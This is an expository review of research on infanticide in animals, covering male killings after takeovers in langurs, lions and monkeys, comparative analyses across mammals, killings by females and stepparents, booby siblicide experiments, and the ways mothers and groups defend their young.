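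In a 1998 article in *American Anthropologist*, the Canadian zoologist Anne Innis Dagg challenged the best-known example, calling the hypothesis of infanticide by male lions a fallacy. She noted that few observers had seen a male lion kill cubs, and that published cases rarely followed the male from the killing to mating with the mother and siring her next litter. She also objected to the use of the lion hypothesis in research on human behavior.

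Packer replied in the same journal in 2000 that infanticide in lions was no fallacy. He could draw on the long-term record of known individuals in the Serengeti, which covers births and cub survival in many prides with and without takeovers. Dagg was right that complete eyewitness sequences were rare, but the hypothesis doesn't require one observer to see every step in a single family. Researchers can establish separately that takeovers raise cub deaths, that males sometimes kill the cubs, that mothers breed sooner after losing them, and that resident males sire the next litters. A critic who accepted all of these and still rejected the hypothesis would need another cause for the deaths that also follows the arrival of new males.

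Her worry about human behavior has more force, although defenders of the lion hypothesis share it. Daly and Perry accept that sexual selection explains infanticide in langurs and lions, but not killings by human stepfathers. In Canada in 1974–1990, stepfathers beat preschool children to death at more than 120 times the rate of birth fathers, but there was still less than one such death per 3,000 children at risk each year. Daly and Perry also point out that many victims had already been assaulted for weeks or months, which raises the burden of care without ending it, and that a killer risked revenge from the child's relatives. Nothing in the data suggests that such killings ever left men with more descendants. Hrdy drew a similar distinction, telling Zimmer that langur males stalked infants for days and that she doubted langur infanticide "tells us much" about people.

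Missing bodies are less of a problem in captive colonies. Gielen and colleagues used 25.5 years of records from long-tailed macaques at Utrecht University. They counted an infant as a victim if someone saw the fatal attack, or if staff found it dead or dying with canine bites, which only males can inflict. Infants under 215 days old were at risk, and a death before that age could bring forward the mother's next birth. No juvenile was attacked or found with such wounds.

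This age limit fits the idea that males kill to bring mothers back to fertility, though it might also arise partly because small infants are easier to kill. The researchers had no paternity data, so they couldn't check the other two conditions. One male killed an infant conceived at the start of his own tenure.

### Accident or adaptation

A third group of critics accepts that males kill infants but denies that selection favored the killing. On this view, infants die because they are in the way when males fight each other or attack females. The anthropologists Thad Bartlett, Robert Sussman and James Cheverud argued for such an explanation in 1993.

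Ren, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Female Resistance to Invading Males Increases Infanticide in Langurs*, reached a similar conclusion from two species of snub-nosed monkey, relatives of the Hanuman langur. One group lived at the Shanghai Wild Animal Park and another in the mountains of Yunnan. They proposed that a new male wants to mate with all the females and becomes dangerous to an infant when its mother resists him.

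The one wild killing described happened in December 2009, 27 days after a male had ousted a group's leader. One morning he ran at a mother, who fled without her eight-month-old infant. He picked it up, and the mother and other females jumped on him. As he ran, the infant fell from his hand, and when he grabbed at it he tore its abdomen. The mother later left it in a tree, where it died at one o'clock. Less than two hours later, she solicited the male and mated with him.

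An episode in captivity suggested that the infant's presence caused the resistance. When keepers returned a breeding male to his group in 1997, the mother of his six-week-old daughter avoided him, although two other females mated with him within two days. Thirty-three minutes after keepers took the infant away for a medical check, the mother solicited the male. When they brought the infant back, she accepted it and no longer avoided him, and he never attacked it.

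Ren and colleagues make a good case that mothers, at least in these species, can be sexually receptive while nursing, and that their reluctance to mate may be a way of protecting the infant. They also observed that a new male doesn't always attack at once. By their count, the known killings came 25 and 28 days after a takeover, and most infants survived takeovers. The wild killing may have gained the male nothing, because the species breeds seasonally and the infant died in winter. If mothers normally give birth every second spring, as those of a related species often do, this one would probably have conceived the following autumn even if her infant had lived.

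Their broader conclusion does not follow as easily. They knew of only five killings in the two species, and admit that the data are too few to determine the evolutionary basis of the behavior. They nevertheless treat the rarity of infanticide as evidence of social pathology. Rarity is poor evidence, because selection can favor a behavior that increases reproduction only in uncommon circumstances. A male that attacks infants because their mothers resist him can also leave more descendants through those attacks. The mother's resistance would then be the immediate trigger, and her earlier conception would explain why selection favored the violent response.

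Gielen and colleagues also take this view of the by-product explanation in general. They regard aggression as the immediate cause and sexual selection as the reason the behavior persists, so they don't see the two as fully exclusive. Their own results are consistent with both. The males that killed at Utrecht were on average more than two and a half years younger than those that did not, the reverse of the pattern in the wild. Males can reach the top rank unusually early in captivity, and young males provoke more fighting. Their violence may therefore have killed some infants whose deaths brought the males little benefit.

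The two explanations make different predictions about the attacks. If the deaths are accidents, they should happen during fights between adults, and males should not return to the same infant. Better evidence comes from golden snub-nosed monkeys at Shennongjia in central China, where researchers followed one group daily from 2006 to 2014. They saw males kill three infants and inferred a fourth killing from the wounds on the body.

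One of the deaths looks like the by-product of a fight. A bachelor male bit an infant while he and a partner were chasing its group's leader, and the infant died four days later. The male did not take over the group until seven months afterward. He then sired the mother's next infant, but her birth interval was about as long as that of a mother whose infant had lived, so he gained nothing by the killing.

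In August 2012, three months after a new male had taken over another group, two females were grooming near him while two unweaned infants played. He rushed at one infant and bit it, and the females rescued it. He attacked the same infant nine days later and again five days after that, and each time females saved it. In September the researchers found it dead with 13 punctures and slashes. Five days later he killed the second infant as its mother held it to her chest. No males were fighting during the witnessed attacks, and his repeated attacks on one infant are hard to explain as accidents.

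At Ramnagar, too, the males made 25 attacks on only 11 infants. The table compares the populations on the three tests.

| Population | Victim not the killer's offspring | Mother conceived sooner | Killer sired her next infant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanuman langurs, Ramnagar | 16 of 16 attacks tested | Yes, if the infant died early enough | 4 of 4 births tested |
| Golden snub-nosed monkeys, Shennongjia | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
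| Lions, Serengeti | Inferred from the males' recent arrival | Yes, after a delay of some months | A resident male sired every cub tested |
| Przewalski's horses | 4 of 5 | No | 1 of 5 |

The fourth case at Shennongjia is less of an exception than it seems. The victim's older sister had adopted it and supplied most of its milk, so its death restored her fertility rather than the biological mother's. The killer sired the sister's next infant, though not the biological mother's.

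Reserve staff fed the monkeys at Shennongjia two or three times a day, so a critic could still blame human influence for the killings there. That objection applies less to the Ramnagar data, which also include more attacks. An explanation based on accident would have to explain why male Hanuman langurs attack the same infants repeatedly and why, in every case tested, the infants were not their own. Sexual selection predicts both. No one has yet measured the advantage directly by comparing the descendants of wild males that kill infants after a takeover with those of males that spare them after similar takeovers.

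## Which species kill the young of others, and which tolerate them

If selection favors infanticide because it lets males breed sooner, infanticide should be common in species where a mother soon becomes fertile again after her infant dies and where males hold their positions only briefly. Lukas and Huchard (2014), in *The evolution of infanticide by males in mammalian societies*, tested this on 260 mammal species. Males kill infants in 119 of them and have not been seen to do so in the other 141.

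They counted a species as infanticidal only if someone had clearly identified an adult male as the killer in a wild population, and as non-infanticidal only if researchers had watched mothers with unweaned young for more than three breeding seasons. Observers rarely witness a killing even among closely watched langurs, so they could easily miss the behavior in a less conspicuous animal studied for only a few seasons. The primatologist Carel van Schaik told The New York Times (2014) that he suspects the true number of infanticidal species is higher.

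Biologists can easily miss infanticide. Nobody had good evidence of it by male bats until *Sexually Selected Infanticide in a Polygynous Bat* (Knörnschild, Ueberschaer and colleagues, 2011) described 100 hours of observation inside a hollow termite nest. The male in the nest attacked two pups 47 times, always while their mothers were away, and one pup died. He mated with the dead pup's mother 11 days later, a week before he mated with the survivor's mother. The researchers took no DNA samples, so they could not tell whether the dead pup was his.

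Solitary, nocturnal animals are probably harder to watch than monkeys in a troop, which would make infanticide look rarer among solitary species than it is. If researchers instead missed killings equally often in all species, the real differences between species would be larger than the recorded ones.

### Correcting for shared ancestry

Closely related species often resemble each other because they inherited the same traits, so they are not independent evidence. Suppose 20 monkey species live in groups and kill infants, while 20 rodent species live alone and do not kill infants. If the monkeys inherited both traits from one ancestor, each trait may have changed only once, and the match across all 40 species could be a coincidence. The evidence for a link would be much stronger if group living had evolved ten separate times and infanticide had followed in eight of them.

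Lukas and Huchard therefore placed their species on a family tree of mammals. They used statistical models in which species that share more ancestry are expected to be more alike, and tested whether infanticide still went with the trait in question. They estimated the strength of this resemblance from the data, on a scale from 0 (relatives are no more alike than any two species) to 1 (relatives are as alike as steady change along the tree would make them). The value was 0.67 in the comparison of yearly and other breeders and 0 in the comparison of male tenure, so ancestry made no difference to the second comparison.

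In a simple comparison, infanticidal species differed from the rest in lifespan and litter size, but the differences disappeared once the models accounted for shared ancestry. Lukas and Huchard think the differences came from group living, which related species tend to share.

### Where males kill

The table gives the share of species in which males kill infants. Yearly breeders are species whose mothers give birth every 360 to 370 days on average.

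| Kind of species | Number of species | Share with infanticide by males |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly breeders | 134 | 28% |
| Other breeders | 97 | 76% |
| Stable groups of both sexes | 112 | 66% |
| Solitary | 78 | 40% |
| Groups of females, joined by males only to mate | 31 | 23% |
| Pairs | 39 | 18% |

Yearly breeding was the only life-history trait that clearly predicted whether males kill infants. This fits the hypothesis that males kill to save time, but it doesn't explain why males kill in 28 percent of yearly breeders. Knörnschild and colleagues note that a mother that loses her infant may produce a better one the next season, which would give a male a reason to kill even when it saves him no time.

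There is weaker evidence that males kill mainly where nursing lasts long relative to pregnancy. Nursing lasts longer than pregnancy in 25 of 45 infanticidal species (56 percent) and 38 of 89 others (43 percent), but this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for yearly breeding. Among the 90 primate species in the sample, the best predictor of infanticide was whether mothers can conceive again right after giving birth, since a male has little reason to kill the young if they can.

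Infanticide is also associated with strong competition among males. Groups have on average 2.5 females per male in infanticidal species and 1.3 in the others. In the median infanticidal species, the top male sires 67 percent of the young, compared with 35 percent where males don't kill. He keeps his position for about two inter-birth intervals, compared with four in the other species. If killing an infant saves a male half an interval, that is a quarter of his time with the mother in infanticidal species and an eighth in the others.

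Only five non-infanticidal species had usable paternity data, and only six had tenure records. The differences in paternity and tenure are about three or four times as large as the sampling error, so chance is unlikely to explain them. But the species with detailed records are the ones biologists have studied longest, and five or six may not represent all 141. The round-eared bat also fits the pattern poorly. A male's tenure can be as short as a year, as expected, but he sires only 46 percent of the pups born in his group. He would risk killing his own pups unless he could recognize them, and nobody knows how he could.

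### The order of events

A correlation between infanticide and unequal groups does not show which came first. Lukas and Huchard modeled each trait as evolving toward an optimum, which could differ between lineages with and without infanticide. If infanticide changes a trait, living species should on average fall short of the optimum, because some lineages began killing too recently to have reached it. If infanticide arises only where the trait is already extreme, the average should be close to the optimum.

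As a further check, they added the stretches of the family tree just before infanticide appeared. This should strengthen the link between the trait and infanticide if the trait changed first, and weaken it if the trait changed afterward.

| Trait in infanticidal species | Average today | Estimated optimum | Link after adding the earlier stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Females per male | 2.5 | 2.4 | Stronger |
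| Testis size for the species' body size (about 0 in other species) | 0.20 | 0.48 | Disappeared |

Groups became unequal first, infanticide followed, and large testes came later. Males whose sperm must compete with other males' sperm tend to have larger testes, so testis size is an indirect measure of how many males a female mates with. The later increase in testis size suggests that females responded to infanticide by mating with more males, which makes it harder for a male to rule out that an infant is his.

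In some lineages, infanticide disappeared after males had evolved large testes. Van Schaik told The New York Times that when promiscuity is high enough, "it does not pay for males to commit infanticide".

According to the same article, the common ancestor of living mammals did not practice infanticide, which evolved separately in several lineages. This history is inferred from living species, since behavior rarely leaves fossils. The loss of infanticide is the least certain part, because if mothers' defenses make killing rare without ending it, field workers may record none, and the lineage will appear to have lost the behavior. The primate sample was also too small to test the order of events separately.

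### The dispute over pair-living

More than a quarter of primate species live in pairs, compared with fewer than 3 percent of all mammals. Opie, Atkinson and colleagues (2013) argued in *Male infanticide leads to social monogamy in primates* that infanticide explains the difference, because a father that stays with one female can protect their infant from other males.

A study of 230 primate species compared three possible causes of pair-living: care by fathers, females living in separate ranges, and infanticide by males. All three were strongly linked with pair-living, separate ranges most strongly, so the case for infanticide as the cause depends on the order of events. In the study's reconstruction, fathers began to care for infants only after pairs had formed, and the shift to separate ranges mostly followed pair-living too. Only infanticide consistently came before pair-living, and it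 usually declined once pairs had formed.

Opie and colleagues cite estimates that infanticide causes 34 percent of infant deaths in mountain gorillas and 64 percent in Hanuman langurs. They suggest that these species don't live in pairs, which would help protect their infants, because they need large groups as a defense against predators.

Lukas and Huchard found no sign that infanticide made solitary mammals more likely to start living in pairs. They argue that the risk of infanticide is low in solitary species, as the ancestors of pair-living mammals were, but males kill young in two out of five solitary species in their sample. Their more direct evidence is that infanticide tended to evolve after mammals had begun to live in groups, too late to explain why solitary animals formed pairs.

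Infanticide is rare among pair-living species today, but this cannot settle the dispute because both sides would expect it. Opie and colleagues think pairs protect their infants, while their opponents think a male with one mate has little chance to take over a group.

The disagreement began in 2013, when Dieter Lukas and the zoologist Tim Clutton-Brock published the opposite conclusion in the same week as Opie's team. Their study of 2,545 mammal species attributed pair-living to females spreading out to defend their food, so that a male could guard only one of them. De Waal and Gavrilets (2013) pointed out that the two teams had used different databases and classified mating systems differently. Lukas and Clutton-Brock (2014) then reexamined the primates in *Evolution of social monogamy in primates* and again found no consistent link between infanticide and pair-living.

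How species are classified matters most for conclusions about their ancestors. Opie and colleagues infer that pair-living primates descended from species in which several males mated with several females, while Lukas and Clutton-Brock trace them to solitary animals. Opie objected in Science News' *Study finds lack of evidence for infanticide link to monogamy* that the label "solitary" hides differences in mating. Solitary dwarf lemurs mostly mate with one partner, while sportive lemurs, also solitary, mate in harems. He also argued that infanticide may benefit male primates unusually strongly, because primate mothers nurse for a long time while their infants' large brains develop.

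A later analysis, *Evolutionary transitions toward pair living in nonhuman primates as stepping stones*, controlled for how researchers had classified each species and found that pair-living primates evolved most often from solitary ancestors. This supports the explanation based on spread-out females. Hrdy told Science News that she was inclined to agree that infanticide probably did not drive solitary females to live with others.

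The argument from order also has a weakness. If infanticide was already widespread among early primates, it would come before pair-living in most lineages whether or not it caused the change. Opie and colleagues partly answer this by finding that species with little infanticide hardly ever switched to pairs, but that result depends on ancestral behavior that nobody can check. Infanticide may have contributed in some primates, but the evidence is against it being the usual cause.

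### Females that kill

Female mammals kill infants too, for different reasons. *The evolution of infanticide by females in mammals* (Lukas and Huchard, 2019) reports that the behavior is widespread, and more frequent where females breed in groups and produce many young in intense bursts. It occurs where another female's young compete with the killer's own dependent young for food, shelter, care or a social position.

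Knörnschild and colleagues give examples of each kind of competition. In group-living carnivores, a dominant female regularly kills the young of her subordinates, who then often help raise hers. Rodent mothers may kill their neighbors' litters, and the neighbors then tend to leave the area. Nursing seals and sea lions often attack other females' pups that try to steal their milk. Some rodent mothers also eat their victims, especially while nursing, when they need the most energy.

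Females of some shorebird species kill the young of other females to win the help of the victims' fathers, which female mammals don't do, according to Daly and Perry. In these shorebirds, the males incubate the eggs alone, and a female may defend a territory that includes the smaller territories of two or more males. When a female drives out a rival, the males are still sitting on the rival's eggs, and she sometimes destroys the eggs. Male care is the scarce resource in these species, as nursing is in langurs, so the sex roles are reversed.

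Lukas and Huchard found that kinship does not reliably stop female mammals from killing infants. Females live among relatives in most species, but whether they killed did not depend directly on how closely related they were, and they sometimes killed the infants of close kin.

Under Hamilton's rule, selection can favor killing a relative's young. Suppose a full sister's litter would produce two surviving young. Because relatedness (*r*) between the sisters is one half, losing both survivors is equivalent to the killer losing one of her own. She gains by killing if the extra food or space lets her raise more than one additional offspring. For a half sister's litter, the gain has to exceed only half an offspring, and for an unrelated female's litter, any gain is enough if the attack is safe.

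Competition can make killing kin especially rewarding. If a burrow has room for a fixed number of young, each niece a female kills can make room for one of her own offspring. The killer then gains twice as much genetically as she loses, even when the mother is her full sister.

The evidence does not show that females kill kin and strangers equally readily. A female in a family group meets her relatives' young every day, so they could make up many of her victims even if she usually spared them. To test whether females spare kin, researchers would have to compare the proportion of relatives among the victims with the proportion among all the infants within reach.

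### Replacement mates that adopt

A bird or mammal that pairs with a widowed parent may kill the existing young, ignore them or help raise them. The newcomer is usually unrelated to the young, so the benefit of helping must come mainly from the widowed parent. Biologists therefore interpret the care as courtship, which gains the newcomer a chance to breed with that parent later.

Daly and Perry summarize the conditions that seem to determine whether a stepparent kills or tolerates the young. Many migratory songbirds die young, rarely breed with the same partner twice, and are less likely to raise another brood with each passing week of the season. A male that fed another male's chicks would probably get nothing in return, and males of these species commonly kill them. In a resident species whose pairs last for years, a widow can make tolerance of her brood a condition of pairing with her.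 The scarcity of mates and territories also matters, as does how much other breeding a stepparent gives up to help.

The length of the bond affects whether a male does better by killing a widow's brood or tolerating it. Suppose that a male that tolerates the brood can expect *n* later broods with the widow if she stays, and that killing it saves enough time for one more. She stays with a tolerant male with probability 0.9 and with a killer with probability 0.6. Tolerance then gives him 0.9*n* later broods on average, and killing gives him 0.6(*n* + 1), so killing is better when *n* is less than 2. If *n* is 1, a killer averages 1.2 broods and a tolerant male 0.9. If *n* is 4, the averages are 3.0 and 3.6.

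*Neolamprologus pulcher*, a cichlid from Lake Tanganyika, breeds about once a month all year in groups with one dominant pair. In *A test of male infanticide as a reproductive tactic in a cichlid fish*, Jindal, Bose and colleagues (2017) replaced the dominant male in 25 laboratory groups that had eggs. In 14 control groups, they removed the male for 15 minutes and then returned him. After 24 hours, far fewer eggs survived in the groups with a new male, even though the young could have become his helpers.

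Yet the new males did not breed sooner. Females in both sets of groups spawned again after about 24 days on average. In a separate experiment, removing a brood had shortened the wait from 39 days to 17, so a male could in principle gain time by eating the eggs. The researchers suspect that plentiful laboratory food let females lay quickly anyway. The eggs also feed the new male, so eating unrelated eggs could evolve even if it saved no time.

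The best evidence on tolerance comes from the green-rumped parrotlet, a small parrot that nests in holes on the Venezuelan savanna and often keeps the same mate for years. *Eviction-driven infanticide and sexually selected adoption and infanticide in a neotropical parrot* (Beissinger and Berg, 2024) covers 2,742 nesting attempts over 27 years. Other parrotlets attacked the eggs or chicks in 256 of them. Both parents were alive at 176 of those nests, where most of the identified attackers were pairs trying to seize the nest hole.

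These attacks became more common as the population grew, as expected if the birds were competing for holes. At nests where a parent had died, the attack rate did not depend on population size, and at widows' nests the attackers were mostly stepfathers. In 29 recorded cases, another pair took over the nest box in the same season, about one for every six nests attacked while both parents were alive. In 17 of these, the new owners were not among the known or suspected attackers, so pairs that kill don't always get the hole.

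There are about three males for every two females in the population, and 90 percent of the 128 widows found a new mate. The researchers call a stepparent adoptive if the brood suffered neither attack nor neglect, and 52 of 110 stepfathers met this definition. At another 23 nests, some chicks died in attacks, and the stepfather then helped raise the rest. The stepfathers were not close relatives of the dead fathers or the widows, so kinship does not explain their care.

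| Outcome for the stepfather | Adopted the brood | Attacked the brood |
|---|---|---|
| Nested with the widow later | 50% | 57% |
| Median wait until that nest | 78 days | 37 days |
| Young raised with her in later nests | About the same | About the same |

Killing the widow's young saved a stepfather about six weeks but did not give him more young of his own, perhaps because a pair can go on breeding for several years. Stepfathers that killed and those that did not both gained a chance to breed, which many males never get. Nearly half of the stepfathers of known age were only a year old, while males usually first breed at two or later, and many stepfathers kept the widow's nest box.

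Killers nested with the widow at least as often as adopters did, so the results do not support the calculation's assumption that widows reject killers. However, the comparison covers only 101 stepfathers and could miss a modest difference. It also does not show what would have happened if a given male had behaved differently. In closely watched nests, 72 percent of adoptive stepfathers never entered the box, compared with 40 percent of stepfathers at attacked nests. Some apparent adopters may have spared the chicks because the widow kept the males out.

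Many stepfathers give only partial care. Bluebird stepfathers sometimes feed a brood, but much less often than fathers do. A parrotlet stepfather may feed only the widow, who then carries the food down to her chicks.

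## How parents, mothers and groups prevent killing

Some parrotlet stepfathers may have spared a brood only because the widow kept them out of the nest box. A killing usually leaves the victim's parents with fewer descendants, so selection can favor parents that prevent it, if prevention is cheap enough. Let *G* be the number of surviving young a parent would gain by stopping the killing, *w* the chance that an attempt works, and *e* the number of future young the parent gives up through effort and risk. Intervening pays when

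*w* × *G* > *e*

In the earlier example of a chick that gains by killing a full sibling, the parents average 0.60 survivors if it kills and 0.70 if it doesn't, so *G* is only 0.10. If an attempt to stop the killing works half the time, the parents should make it only if it loses them less than 0.05 of a chick.

A mother has more to lose when a new male threatens her infant than the chick's parents do. In the langur example, the death of a newborn lets her conceive ten months sooner. She bears one infant every 18 months, so she gains about 0.56 of an infant for the one she lost. Her net loss is about 0.44 of an infant, more than four times that of the chick's parents. The numbers are invented, but a difference like this may explain why observers often see mothers fight infanticidal males and rarely see parents intervene between their chicks.

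### The booby brood exchange

If parents prevent attacks, an observer at an ordinary nest sees nothing happen. Lougheed and Anderson therefore swapped broods between Nazca boobies and blue-footed boobies, which nest in adjoining colonies on Isla Española, in December 1992 and January 1993. They moved 20 two-chick broods of each species into nests of the other on the day the junior chick hatched, and left 25 Nazca broods and 17 blue-footed broods in place. The chicks in each brood had hatched three to five days apart, a range the study controlled because the gap affects the killing. After 15 days, they returned the moved chicks to their original nests.

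| Chicks | Adults and nest | Juniors that died within 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Nazca | Nazca | 25 of 25 |
| Nazca | Blue-footed | 16 of 20 |
| Blue-footed | Nazca | 8 of 20 |
| Blue-footed | Blue-footed | 0 of 17 |

No senior chick died. Observers saw three of the deaths in the swapped broods, and each time the senior had pushed the junior out. Two of those three seniors were blue-footed chicks in Nazca nests.

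The chicks' species affected junior deaths more than the adults and their nests did, but both mattered. Nazca juniors died more often than blue-footed ones, by 60 percentage points in Nazca nests and 80 points in blue-footed nests. Juniors of both species died less often under blue-footed adults than under Nazca adults, by 20 points for Nazca juniors and 40 points for blue-footed ones. The 20-point difference is the weaker finding, since it depends on four surviving juniors and would arise by chance about three times in a hundred.

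Nazca booby senior chicks that killed their siblings in blue-footed booby nests also took three days longer than usual to do so. In one of these nests, observers twice saw the senior chick try to eject its sibling, which got back into the nest both times. By the next day the sibling was gone.

Moving the chicks did not cause the deaths. When the researchers swapped broods within each species in 1995, all 22 Nazca juniors died and all 20 blue-footed juniors lived. Hunger doesn't explain the deaths either. Blue-footed seniors that killed in Nazca nests weighed an average of 175 grams on the day their sibling died, compared with 161 grams for seniors of the same age in blue-footed nests. But the blue-footed broods in Nazca nests had hatched about a day closer together than the Nazca broods there, which may have saved a few juniors and exaggerated the difference between the two species' chicks.

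Lougheed and Anderson infer that roughly half of senior blue-footed booby chicks try to eject a newly hatched sibling and that their parents normally stop them. With only 20 broods, the true share could be between a fifth and nearly two-thirds. The result is odd because a hatchling needs very little food, and the same seniors that would kill it in its first days tolerate it weeks later, when it eats far more. The early attacks may be a by-product of the aggression that seniors need later in bad seasons. They may also train the junior to submit, which would benefit the senior even if it never kills. Or an early death may benefit the senior but harm its parents' reproductive success, as O'Connor's theory of conflict allows. The experiment shows that something about the adults or their nests restrains the senior, but it doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

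### The shape of the nest

The swapped chicks got a new nest as well as new adults. Anderson (1995), in *The Role of Parents in Sibilicidal Brood Reduction of Two Booby Species*, had already measured the difference between the nests. Nazca boobies clear debris from a nearly flat patch of ground, while blue-footed boobies dig a bowl. At hatching, the blue-footed nest is about 45 millimeters deep and the Nazca nest 22. A blue-footed senior chick that tries to evict its sibling has to push it up a slope 64 percent steeper and 38 percent longer than in a Nazca nest. Anderson twice saw a blue-footed senior shove a hatchling out from under the parent, and both times the hatchling rolled back down into the parent's shade.

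Blue-footed parents maintain the bowl. Anderson filled eight nests with packed dirt while they still held eggs, and within about two days the parents had dug them out to their original depth. The bowls are steepest just after hatching, when early killing would otherwise occur. But they also collect water. On the eight days in 1986 when at least 10 millimeters of rain fell, the bowls flooded and 17 blue-footed chicks aged 20 days or less died, more than half of all the deaths at that age during the season. None of the Nazca seniors that died at that age died on a day of heavy rain. If the bowl had no benefit, one would expect blue-footed boobies to nest on flatter ground.

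Soil is not the reason blue-footed booby nests are twice as deep as Nazca booby nests, because the same digging effort produces a hole only about 20 percent shallower in the Nazca area. But the evidence that a deeper nest bowl protects chicks comes from comparing two species, and a direct test would require reshaping nests during the days when senior chicks attack. The protection is also incomplete, since Nazca seniors killed in 16 of 20 blue-footed nests. A deep bowl seems to stop a chick that attacks halfheartedly but only delay one that keeps trying.

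### Why Nazca parents let the killing happen

An ejected Nazca junior often lies within a meter of its parent, sometimes for days, and the parent keeps predators away from it while it dies. The parent could easily pick it up, but the senior would throw it out again. To keep both chicks, a parent would have to guard them for weeks. When Anderson kept two chicks alive, both parents were away from the nest for up to eight hours a day, leaving the junior unprotected.

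The gain from guarding it is also doubtful, because about 15 percent fewer of the mothers in Anderson's experiment returned to breed the following year. If a mother can expect three more fledglings over the rest of her life, a 15 percent loss is 0.45 fledglings, so raising both chicks would have to add nearly half a fledgling this season to make up for it. The loss would be smaller if some of the missing mothers had only skipped a year.

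By then, the second egg has also provided most of its value as insurance against losing the first. A younger blue-footed booby chick is worth more to its parents because they can raise both chicks in many seasons. By blocking the early attacks, the parents preserve the chance of raising both until the season's food supply becomes clear.

### Mating with several males

A female monkey can't easily stop a male from attacking her infant, but she can change what he would gain by killing it. In paternity confusion, a female mates with several males so that none can rule out being the father of her young. Let *p* be the chance that a male fathered her infant and *q* the chance that he will father her next one. In the langur example, killing a newborn gave a male that was sure to father the next infant an average of 0.56 more surviving infants. A male therefore gains 0.56*q* surviving infants by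 killing and loses *p*. If the mother is as likely to conceive by him next time as she was last time, *p* equals *q*, and killing lowers his fitness however small the two are.

By the same calculation, the defense fails against a male that has just arrived, because his *p* is zero and any chance of fathering the next infant makes killing worthwhile. The attacks at Ramnagar fit this, since no tested attacker was the infant's father. A pregnant female can try to fool a newcomer by mating with him, but the males at Ramnagar seemed to disregard such matings.

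Lionesses and hamadryas baboons with dependent young often become sexually active soon after a takeover without being fertile (Smit 2025, *Strategies, costs and counter‐strategies to sexual coercion*). Female mouse lemurs mate with as many males as they can in a short time, and this defense against infanticide seems to work well, according to *Females protect offspring from infanticide by forcing males to compete through sperm* (2014). The history of testis size across mammals also suggests that mating with many males can end infanticide.

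Mating with many males takes time, and where males are widely scattered, a female may not be able to reach enough of them. A male she would not have chosen may also father her offspring. Some female primates reduce this problem with swellings that signal how fertile they are. A female can mate with the dominant male when the swelling peaks and with lower-ranking males on other days, which gives each lower-ranking male a small chance of paternity.

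### Lionesses that defend cubs together

A male lion is much larger than a lioness, so a mother alone is at a disadvantage. Smit reports from field studies that lionesses in larger prides are more likely to repel infanticidal males. Even unrelated lionesses may join the defense.

Lionesses also need warning of dangerous males. In playback experiments by Karen McComb and her colleagues on wild African lions, lionesses reacted much more strongly to the roars of unfamiliar males than to those of resident males. *Factors influencing within-group conflict over defence against conspecific outsiders seeking breeding positions* attributes the difference to the danger that strange males pose to small cubs. The experiments show that lionesses can recognize dangerous males before seeing them, but not how many cubs this warning saves.

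A mother can be injured or killed while defending her infant, and even several defenders may fail. The snub-nosed monkey infant in Yunnan died although several females jumped on the male that had seized it. In the Utrecht macaque colony, Gielen and colleagues saw some mothers fight off attacking males, but infants of experienced mothers were no safer than others. They suspect that a mother's weight, fighting ability or temperament matters more than her experience.

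Joint defense helps, but it probably isn't why females live in groups, since group living generally came before infanticide. Lukas and Huchard also found no general link between the risk of infanticide and how gregarious females are. In white-faced capuchins, well-connected females even run a higher risk of losing an infant to a male, probably because they spend more time in the middle of the group, where they meet more males.

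### Protection by a resident male

A male gains by defending an infant he has probably fathered. In chacma baboons, nursing mothers form close associations with particular males, often called friendships. Ryne Palombit, Robert Seyfarth and Dorothy Cheney reported in 1997 that a mother's male friend reacted more strongly than other males to recordings of her screams. His response weakened after her infant died, as one would expect if the friendship served to protect the infant.

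Males already in the group can protect infants this way only if they stay after a newcomer arrives. In many primates they do, according to *Contrasting effects of male immigration and rainfall on rank-related patterns of miscarriage*, a study of olive baboons. Even so, infanticide is frequent in chacma baboons, though rare in olive baboons. Chacma newcomers rise to the top quickly and are likely to father the next infants, while olive newcomers rise slowly and lower-ranking males have other ways to mate. Protectors can therefore face much more determined attackers in chacma baboons than in olive baboons.

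In single-male groups, the male's defense of infants ends when he dies or loses the group. Female gorillas that move between groups prefer groups with more males, where other males could still protect their infants if one were lost. The females also compete with each other for access to a protector.

### Leaving the group

A mother can also take her infant away. After takeovers in several primates, nursing or pregnant females leave with the ousted male, while females without infants usually stay with the newcomer. Leaving keeps the infant near its probable father. Smit adds that their leaving can also protect infants left behind, because a new male that keeps attacking may drive away the remaining mothers and lose more matings than he gains.

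Some females leave without any male, as lionesses do, which is dangerous in species that depend on males for protection. The mother of an older infant can instead wean it abruptly after a takeover, as ursine colobus monkeys have done. This removes the new male's reason to kill the infant but may lower its chance of survival. Smit's review is qualitative, so it documents these behaviors but doesn't estimate how many infants they save.

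### Ending a pregnancy

Females of some rodents and primates lose their pregnancies after exposure to an unfamiliar male, which biologists call the Bruce effect. The best-known case in the wild is the gelada, a grass-eating monkey of the Ethiopian highlands. Eila Roberts and her colleagues reported in 2012 that geladas lost 80 percent of pregnancies in the weeks after a new male replaced the dominant one.

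Ending a pregnancy destroys an offspring, so it can benefit the mother only if she would probably have lost the infant anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pregnancy takes six months and a female needs two months to conceive again. If she ends a pregnancy, her next infant is born in month 8 and is safe from the new male because he sired it. If she continues a pregnancy with four months left, her infant is born in month 4, but if the male kills it, the next is born in month 12. If the risk of infanticide is *k*, her next surviving infant is born on average in month 4 + 8*k*, so ending the pregnancy is better when *k* is more than one half. With one month left, the risk would have to exceed seven-eighths.

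Losing a pregnancy after a new male takes over makes sense for a mother early on and where infanticide is very likely. It makes much less sense in olive baboons, whose infants new males seldom kill. The losses may instead benefit the male, because a female who miscarries becomes fertile again sooner, and males of some species attack pregnant females until they miscarry. A high rate of loss after takeovers therefore doesn't prove that the mother benefits. Roberts and her colleagues had better evidence in the intervals between births, which suggested a benefit to females whose infants would otherwise have been at risk.

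### Rescuing eagle chicks

Conservationists have intervened directly in siblicide among lesser spotted eagles, which are close to extinction in Germany. About two-thirds of pairs there lay two eggs, but the older chick nearly always kills the younger. This often happens even when there is enough food, according to the University of Amsterdam (2017). Even so, observers in Slovakia recorded 64 cases between 1981 and 2008 in which two young fledged from one nest without help (*Records of the Lesser Spotted Eagle (Aquila pomarina) nests with two fledged* (2012)).

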